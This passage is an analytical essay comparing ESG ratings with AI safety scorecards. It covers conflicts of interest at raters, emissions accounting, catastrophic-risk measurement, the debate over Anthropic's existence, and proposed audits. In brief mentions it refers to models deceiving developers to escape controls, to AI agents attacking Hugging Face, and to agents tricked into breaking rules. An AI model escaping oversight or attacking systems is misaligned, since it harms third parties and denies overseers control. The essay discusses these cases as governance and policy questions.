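S&P can fairly argue that discrimination and road deaths are harms too, and that ignoring them because a company makes electric cars would make an ESG rating worse. Tesla's net effect on emissions is also less clear than it seems. Tesla has sold emissions credits to other carmakers, which let them sell more petrol cars than the rules would otherwise have allowed, but its success may also have pushed them to develop electric cars years earlier. S&P did not mention either effect when it gave its reasons.

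### Green patents from oil companies

ExxonMobil's net effect may be better in one respect than its emissions suggest. In *The ESG-Innovation Disconnect*, a working paper revised in 2024, Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen (2020) found that oil, gas and other energy producers were among the main US sources of green patents, which cover technology that reduces environmental damage. These companies tend to have low ESG scores, and many ESG funds refuse to hold them.

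Green patents make up about 12 percent of energy companies' patents, compared with about 5 percent for the average company that has any. Other inventors also cite energy companies' green patents more often, and 74 percent of the citations come from outside the industry. The energy companies developed over 98 percent of these inventions in-house rather than buying them. They also account for 65 percent of the earliest patents on storing carbon dioxide underground and undersea. Senz, writing about an earlier version of the study, reports that ExxonMobil ranked 11th among all producers of green patents issued between 2008 and 2017.

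Cohen and colleagues argue against crediting ESG investors with pressing oil companies to do this research, because the pattern goes back to the 1980s, well before anyone used the term ESG.

The study shows that a company with a low score can do research that many others build on, but it doesn't show that an oil company's net effect is good. Patenting a way to store carbon doesn't mean that any carbon gets stored, although Cohen and colleagues find that companies with more green patents earn more of their revenue from low-carbon products. The fuel that a large oil company sells can release hundreds of millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and its inventions would have to prevent as much elsewhere to make up for it.

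### Supply chains and avoided emissions

Companies report emissions in three categories. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, and scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity and other energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of its products.

People who want to count scope 3 point out that an oil company could otherwise report only the emissions from its wells and refineries, even though most of the carbon is released when customers burn the fuel. A manufacturer could also look cleaner by contracting out its dirtiest work. Opponents object that companies don't control these emissions and often have to estimate them. They also object to double counting. When a delivery firm's van burns petrol, the same carbon is scope 1 for the delivery firm and scope 3 for both the oil company and the carmaker.

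Both sides are right about the facts, and whether scope 3 is useful depends on the purpose. It helps show how much a company's business relies on carbon, but adding up every company's scope 3 does not give the world's emissions.

Counting scope 3 still doesn't give a company's net effect. It takes energy to build and charge an electric car, so a carmaker's scope 3 emissions rise with every one it sells, even if the buyer scraps a petrol car. To get credit for the petrol car, the carmaker has to claim avoided emissions:

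avoided emissions = emissions without the product − emissions with it

The result depends on what the buyer would have done otherwise. Suppose an electric car causes 20 tonnes of emissions over its life and a petrol car causes 50. If the buyer would have bought the petrol car, the electric one avoids 30 tonnes. If the buyer would have bought a rival's electric car with the same emissions, it avoids nothing. If the buyer would have taken the bus and caused 5 tonnes, the car adds 15. Carmakers have an incentive to assume the first case because it makes their cars look most beneficial.

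The World Resources Institute's *Estimating and Reporting the Comparative Emissions Impacts of Products* offers a framework for disclosing negative impacts as well as positive ones. Business groups have also accepted limits on what companies can claim. Global ELR's *WBSCD publishes new guidance on avoided emissions* (2023) summarises advice from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development that companies should report avoided emissions separately from scopes 1, 2 and 3. The council also says companies shouldn't subtract avoided emissions from their own emissions or use them to claim that they have reached net zero.

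The most widely used accounting rules may soon make this separation more formal. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) proposes separating a company's emissions inventory from an "impact statement". The inventory allocates emissions to companies, while the impact statement would estimate how an action changed total emissions, compared with a baseline in which the company hadn't taken it. GHG Protocol hasn't decided whether to make the impact statement compulsory, and it plans to consult on a complete draft in 2027.

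Even that statement would cover only particular actions and products. Estimating the effect of a company's existence is harder, because it requires working out what its staff, investors and competitors would have done without it.

### Why catastrophic risk is harder to count than carbon

Carbon accountants may disagree about the baseline, but they agree on what to count. They can convert methane and other gases into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne does about the same damage to the climate whoever emits it.

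Catastrophic AI risk has no agreed unit. One researcher might estimate the chance of human extinction, another the expected number of deaths, and a third the chance that people permanently lose control of AI systems. A policy that lowers one of these could raise another. Under SaferAI's method, developers should state how much risk they will accept as a probability and a severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers, and all twelve scored below 25 percent on this criterion. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

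Even with a common unit, the risks from different developers wouldn't add up the way direct emissions do. Suppose two developers are racing, and each has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 10 percent. If either one didn't exist, the other would take its time and have only a 2 percent chance. Each company's net effect is therefore about 8 percentage points, and the two net effects add up to about 16 points, which is more than the total risk.

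The sum of companies' net effects can also understate the harm they cause together. Suppose two developers are about to release models that could each help terrorists make the same weapon, and one model would be enough. If either company holds back alone, nothing changes, so each has a net effect of zero, even though together they create a real danger. Each can truthfully say that its own restraint would be pointless. Developers that make their pause pledges conditional on what competitors do reason similarly.

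Energy markets also have such interactions, since one power station may increase its output when another closes. But researchers can measure both stations' output every year, see how much of the reduction was real, and correct their estimates.

For AI catastrophes, the yearly measurement may be zero until it is too late. Suppose one developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 4 percent chance. The safer one will get through five years without a catastrophe with a probability of about 90 percent (0.98⁵), and the more dangerous one with a probability of about 82 percent (0.96⁵). An observer who watches a developer for five quiet years, having started out thinking it equally likely to be either kind, should now put the chance that it is the safer kind at only 53 percent:

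0.904 / (0.904 + 0.815) ≈ 0.53

Smaller incidents are more common and can supply some of the missing evidence. But as the agent breaches of 2026 showed, the number of incidents depends heavily on how capable a company's agents are and how well it detects and reports problems. These incidents also provide very little evidence about whether a developer pushed its rivals to move faster.

### Anthropic's founding premise

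The argument over whether Anthropic should exist is the clearest example of the difference between a company's practices and its net effect. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on the premise that powerful AI is probably coming whether or not they build it, so it is better to have a safety-focused developer at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This is a claim about net effect, and the company's first-place C+ in the AI Safety Index doesn't settle it, even if the grade accurately reflects Anthropic's practices.

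Anthropic's defenders argue that if the company didn't exist, most of its researchers, computing power and investors' money would probably go to other developers. The world would then lose a comparatively careful company and keep most of the risk. They also argue that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to such models and a company willing to fund research on them.

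Defenders can also point to Anthropic's influence on standards. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. Lawmakers in California and the EU have since built such frameworks into their rules.

A more recent example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute says Mythos found thousands of them, in nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Defenders can say that if someone was going to build such a model in 2026, it was better that the first company to build one was willing to restrict it.

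Critics reply that powerful AI is coming so fast partly because of Anthropic. A third strong competitor gives OpenAI and Google another reason to hurry, and its success encourages investors to put money into all three. Mythos also showed every rival and government what was possible. Critics can add that OpenAI's founders used the same reasoning in 2015, when they started the company partly because they worried that Google would develop AI without enough care. If every new developer can justify itself by the carelessness of the others, companies will keep joining the race.

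Critics also doubt that Anthropic's care will last. Its plan depends on staying near the frontier, so it can't exercise much of the restraint that was supposed to set it apart. They see the weakening of its pause pledge as evidence of this. Some of its safety research may also make models more useful and easier to sell, which speeds up the AI race further. And a company with a good reputation can make a dangerous race look respectable. The open letter that the Center for AI Safety released before Anthropic's stock market debut raised a similar concern.

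The best historical evidence on each side has the same weakness, which is that events might have gone the same way without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might still have written safety frameworks, since governments were asking developers for safety policies in the autumn of 2023. OpenAI and Google might also have moved just as fast, since they were racing each other after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, months before Anthropic had a chatbot on sale.

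Military contracts raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A reviewer of practices has good reason to credit the refusal. Whether it reduced the use of AI for either purpose depends on what other suppliers agreed to, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships.

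Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that several well-funded companies in several countries stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped. Defenders can say that this follows from the premise, because a joint pause, unlike a pause by one company, doesn't give the lead to someone else, and a leading developer has more say in whether a joint pause happens. Critics can point out that no company has committed to going first, so each can endorse a pause and keep developing.

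The answer may also depend on the date. Someone could think that founding Anthropic in 2021 sped up the race, but that closing it now would make things worse because rivals would keep their pace and face less pressure to be careful. Someone else could think that a small safety-focused company did good in its early years but now does harm as a leader with shareholders to satisfy.

Much of this disagreement is about how Anthropic affects its rivals' speed, the kind of effect shown in the second row of the invented table. Nobody has a good estimate of it, so Anthropic's grades are weak evidence for either side. They support the claim that the company is more careful than its competitors, but many critics of the premise could accept that claim.

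### The part of net effect that practices do reveal

People who grade practices can accept all of this and reply that practices are still the best available evidence about one part of net effect, the harm from a developer's own systems. This is a good reply, because a developer's testing, safeguards and monitoring of its agents plausibly affect how often its systems cause harm. Test results offer some support, since companies with higher overall scores in the AI Safety Index also had agents that were harder to trick into breaking their rules.

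Even for this part, a practice score leaves out exposure, so a careful company with a very capable model may cause more harm than a careless one with a weak model.

A practice score is most useful for comparing developers that are alike in other ways:

difference in net effect = difference in harm from own systems + difference in all other effects

If two developers have equally capable models and similar influence on rivals, research and law, the last term is close to zero, and the developer with better practices probably has the better net effect. This comparison may roughly work for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it probably doesn't for Anthropic and Mistral, because a new Anthropic model is much more likely than a new Mistral model to change what other developers do.

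A practice score can be useful to a hospital choosing between two equally capable models, since its choice will hardly affect how fast the industry moves. A legislator deciding whether to limit the number of frontier developers, or a researcher deciding whether to join one at all, also needs an estimate of other effects, such as the effect on the industry's pace.

The same distinction applies to improvements within a company. Protecting whistleblowers or paying outsiders to report flaws takes little time, so rivals have no particular reason to react, and any reduction in harm from the company's own systems probably also reduces total risk. Delaying a powerful model for six months, however, may prevent more harm than all such measures combined, or it may let a less careful developer take the lead.

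## Who pays the raters and who oversees them

Regulators can ban arrangements that reward raters for rating companies too favorably, and a nonprofit with nothing to sell can do the rating instead. Either remedy helps only to the extent that the faults of ESG ratings come from how raters make money rather than from what they measure.

### Who pays for a rating

A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency such as Moody's or S&P to rate them, so the agency's revenue comes from the companies it rates. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, cite extensive research showing that this makes credit ratings too generous. Investors, by contrast, have mostly paid for ESG ratings, which removes the most obvious reason to please a rated company.

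No event exposes an overly generous ESG rating the way a default exposes an overly generous credit rating. An ESG rater therefore risks less by letting other interests influence its scores, and large financial firms have many such interests.

### Clients of the parent company

When Moody's bought Vigeo Eiris and S&P bought RobecoSAM's ESG ratings business in 2019, the companies that paid either buyer for credit ratings became indirect customers of an ESG rater. Li and colleagues use this to test for favouritism:

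bias = change in clients' ESG ratings − change in other companies' ESG ratings

The study compares each rating with the consensus of Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics. If a client had really improved, those three should have raised their ratings too, so the improvement would mostly cancel out in the comparison.

Across more than 25,000 ratings, Li and colleagues find that clients gained about 0.17 standard deviations, enough to lift a company from the 50th percentile to about the 57th in a bell-shaped distribution. Mirova's *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* reports that the two groups' ratings hadn't diverged before the purchases. The third of clients with the closest credit-rating relationships gained about twice as much as the third with the loosest.

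Under the new owners, the ratings became worse at predicting later ESG news, and among clients, higher ratings even went with higher greenhouse gas emissions in later years. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that the owners rated their clients higher because their credit analysts had seen favorable confidential information that other raters lacked. Such information should have made the ratings better at predicting the news.

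Both sides also seem to have gained. Clients with inflated ratings issued more green bonds, which fund environmental projects, and did so more cheaply. The credit rating agencies kept more of those clients' business. Li and colleagues have no direct evidence of how anyone inside Moody's or S&P influenced a rating, and the three raters they use for comparison may have biases of their own. Still, they found less inflation at companies with more transparent ESG disclosure, perhaps because outsiders could notice it more easily.

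### Shared owners and index fees

A rater's shareholders can also have an interest in its ratings. Suppose a fund manager owns part of a rater and part of a carmaker. If the carmaker's rating rises, the manager's ESG funds look better and may attract more money. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) calls a company like this carmaker a "sister firm" of the rater. The paper studies KLD, whose large shareholders they could trace back to 2010 because it belongs to a listed company.

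When a change in the ownership of KLD, an ESG rater, gave it a shared owner with a company, KLD raised that company's rating, while other agencies left theirs unchanged. The effect was stronger when the shared owner held a larger stake in KLD. Among these sister firms, those with high initial ratings later performed worse on ESG matters, which is hard to explain if KLD had simply learned something good about them.

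The extra credit went mainly to issues with little bearing on a company's finances, according to Mirova's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*. These may be the easiest scores to raise without investors objecting. Part of the effect seems to come from shared owners passing on favourable but unimportant information. Tang and colleagues consider owners' influence the better explanation overall but don't claim to have proved it. They also warn that one rater studied over a short period may not represent the industry.

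Index fees could create another conflict of interest. Ballotpedia's *Study argues ESG raters could have conflicts of interest* (2023) describes research comparing MSCI, which earns more than 60 percent of its operating revenue from licensing indexes, with Refinitiv, which mostly sells data. An ESG index is easier to license if its shares have done well, so MSCI has a reason to give higher ratings to companies with high returns. The researchers report that companies with higher returns receive higher ratings.

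### Old scores that changed

Investors who pay for ratings want them to help make money. A rater can offer that by predicting returns, or it can make its past scores appear to have predicted returns.

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that Refinitiv's scores for past years had changed. They downloaded the scores for 2011 to 2017 in September 2018 and again in September 2020. For the same companies in the same years, the median overall score was 18 percent lower in the second download, and the median environmental score was 44 percent lower. Only 70 percent of the company-years in the top tenth in one download were also in the top tenth in the other.

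Refinitiv announced a new scoring method in April 2020 and applied it to past scores too. The new method weighted each topic by its importance to the company's industry. It also gave companies zero for an unanswered yes-or-no question, instead of half a point, which lowered the past scores of companies that had disclosed little.

The changes mattered a great deal to anyone studying returns.

| Combined environmental and social score | Original data | Rewritten data |
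|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on later returns | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| t-statistic (about 2 or more is conventionally significant) | 0.06 | 2.43 |

In the rewritten data, companies with scores one standard deviation higher had annual returns about 0.94 percentage points higher. Investors couldn't have earned this extra return by following the scores, because the rewritten scores didn't exist yet. Companies whose stock did well in a given year also tended to get better environmental and social scores for that year in the rewrite. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner think the likely reason is that Refinitiv had an incentive to strengthen the link between its scores and returns.

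They also found smaller changes that Refinitiv hadn't announced. Between two downloads six weeks apart in early 2021, 86 percent of the historical scores changed, although the underlying data had changed for only 6 percent of them. Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* reports that a spokesperson rejected the claim of unannounced changes.

The 86 percent is less alarming than it sounds because Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks, so a correction to one company can move many others. If a company falls from 10th to 90th place out of 100, eighty companies each move up one place even though their data hasn't changed. Most of the six-week changes were small, and at least 98 percent of the company-years in the top tenth stayed there. But percentile ranking doesn't explain why scores more than three years old changed at all, since Refinitiv had told users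 in 2020 that it would not change them.

In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling a separate subscription to scores as they stood on past dates. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suggest this may have been a response to an earlier version of their paper.

### How much the incentives explain

The bias towards clients is small next to the ordinary disagreement between raters. Two raters whose standardised scores have a correlation of 0.54, the average among the six ESG raters compared earlier, differ by an amount with a variance of:

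2 × (1 − 0.54) = 0.92

Suppose one of them adds 0.17 to the scores of half the companies. That contributes about:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.17² ≈ 0.007

This kind of favouritism would account for less than 1 percent of the variance in the gap between the two raters. The calculation doesn't cover other conflicts of interest or any pressure that pushes all raters in the same direction. Even so, an incentive would have to be far stronger than this one to be a main cause of the disagreement.

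The timing also suggests that measurement is the larger problem. KLD's marks for good environmental practices already failed to predict lower pollution before MSCI owned KLD and before Moody's and S&P bought any ESG raters.

Conflicts of interest can still matter in particular cases. For example, a company selling green bonds gains from a slightly better rating whether or not the original rating was accurate.

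### European and British rules

The EU's Regulation 2024/3005, which by its own terms has applied since 2 July 2026, deals with raters' incentives. Firms that sell ESG ratings in the EU need authorisation, normally from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial markets regulator. They must separate rating from certain other businesses, publish their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest. Li and colleagues' findings appear in a proposal for the regulation. *Navigating New Waters*, a paper on accounting firms as ESG raters, notes that legislators also banned ESG raters, late in the process, from auditing companies' financial statements.

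Putting a rater's businesses in separate companies may reduce the bias at Moody's and S&P less than expected, because those companies can still have the same parent. Vigeo Eiris was a Moody's subsidiary when its ratings of Moody's clients rose, and Li and colleagues suspect that pressure can spread through a parent company's culture without anyone giving an order. Ties through shared shareholders are even harder to remove, because the largest fund managers own part of almost every listed company. Disclosure at least lets buyers see these ties and give the rating less weight.

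The UK is moving more slowly. In December 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, proposed rules on transparency, governance and conflicts of interest. It planned for them to take effect in June 2028.

The EU regulation doesn't prescribe how to rate a company, so a rater can still give high marks for a well-written policy as long as it explains that it does so. The regulation therefore doesn't fix the measurement problem, but there is a serious argument that it shouldn't try to.

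Berg and colleagues argue in *The Signal in the Noise* that no single set of weights could represent what the public wants. They use a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Suppose three investors rank three issues:

| Investor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Climate | Discrimination | Poverty |
| B | Discrimination | Poverty | Climate |
| C | Poverty | Climate | Discrimination |

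By two votes to one, a group of three investors considers climate more important than discrimination, discrimination more important than poverty, and poverty more important than climate. Each investor has a consistent ranking but the group doesn't, so a regulator who fixed the weights on these issues would impose someone's preferences on everyone else.

Voting paradoxes are a good argument against official weights, but weights account for only about 6 percent of the disagreement between ESG raters. Most of it comes from how raters score the same issue, and the paradoxes don't prevent a regulator from requiring one way to count workplace deaths. Berg and colleagues would instead apply that requirement to companies' disclosures. They also want raters to sort their scores into the same categories, so that an investor could use one rater's score for water and another's for labour practices.

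### How independent the AI raters are

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index for free and doesn't sell ratings to developers or investors, but it depends on donors. Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, gave it $10 million in 2015. The gift doesn't seem to have made the institute much more lenient toward xAI, which received an F in July 2026.

The institute's campaigns are a more relevant interest. It organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and then made endorsing the statement one of the index's indicators. A company can disagree with that policy and still be careful. The indicator probably has little effect on the ranking, since few companies trying to build superintelligence are likely to endorse a ban.

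The credit for answering the institute's own survey could matter more. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, full marks for answering would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score (4.3 / 60). Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. The credit alone could therefore have determined which of them came fifth, apart from any benefit Z.ai got from what its answers said.

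The institute says it chose its reviewers partly for their absence of conflicts of interest. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. This isn't a financial conflict, but a campaigner for binding rules has some interest in low grades for voluntary efforts, just as a developer has an interest in high ones. However, excluding everyone with a public view on AI policy would rule out many of the people who know the subject best. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether reviewers' policy views affect their grades. But confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, some of which fund research in their fields.

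SaferAI has a conflict of interest closer to those of ESG raters, because it helped write the G42 framework that it ranks third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes. The high rank could arise without favouritism, because an organisation that knows its own criteria will naturally help a company write a document that meets them.

G42's place depends on one of SaferAI's four headings.

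| Company | Average of risk identification, analysis and treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 20% | 38% |
| Meta | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 23% | 12% |

If SaferAI left governance out of its scoring, G42 would fall from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. A company can also raise its governance score a lot by describing who is responsible for what. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score, so a sceptic can read G42's framework and check its 38 percent. EU law would require an ESG rater to keep advice to companies separate from its ratings. SaferAI could voluntarily adopt the same rule by leaving companies it has advised out of the ranking.

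AI raters can also easily guard against scores being changed after publication. The Future of Life Institute issues dated editions, so anyone who saves the reports can compare old grades with new ones. It has kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, so a small part of any change in a company's grade may come from the change in method. Ratings on a regularly updated website are easier to alter without a trace, which a public archive of past versions would prevent.

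### Where verified facts could come from

Neither organisation can independently verify whether developers do what they claim. Several new laws and promises could provide some of the information they lack.

| Measure | Would it verify practices? | Would it record outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: outside audits from 2028 | Yes | Only if auditors also examine incident records |
| California SB 53: incident reports to the state | No | Yes, for the gravest incidents |
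| California AB 1405: a registry of AI auditors | No, but it would help people check the auditors | No |
| EU code of practice: reports to the AI Office | Partly | Yes, for serious incidents |
| Outside evaluators promised by developers | Yes, as far as their access allows | Possibly |

The biggest gap in SaferAI's ratings is that they can't show whether a company follows its framework. The Illinois audits address this gap. Many developers will start from very little, since seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving even an internal auditor. An audit that confirms a company follows its framework would still not show whether the framework is strict enough.

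California's incident reports come closest to an outcome measure, but they will miss a lot. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophe, but also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably count only under the deception category, if at all. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. The state is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, which could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but raters couldn't use them to grade developers because the developers won't be named.

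Under the EU's code of practice, developers send the AI Office their frameworks and reports on their most capable models. They also report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, so the code should capture more incidents than California's definition does. Much of this material will stay with the AI Office, so officials may know far more than the raters do unless the office publishes at least the number of incidents at each company.

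Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators with access to training runs and monitoring logs could check practices as they happen and count incidents that never become public. But these promises are easier to withdraw than a law, and a company that chooses its evaluators can also choose what they see. The Future of Life Institute's latest survey makes a sensible start by asking developers whether their evaluators have financial or governance ties to them or depend on them commercially.

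Audits could bring back the payment problem that nonprofit scorecards avoid. If each developer picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor depends on the company it judges, as a credit rating agency does. A registry like the one in AB 1405 would make an auditor's record easier to trace but wouldn't change who pays. A stronger rule would have a regulator assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers. Even then, few people have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one or hope to.
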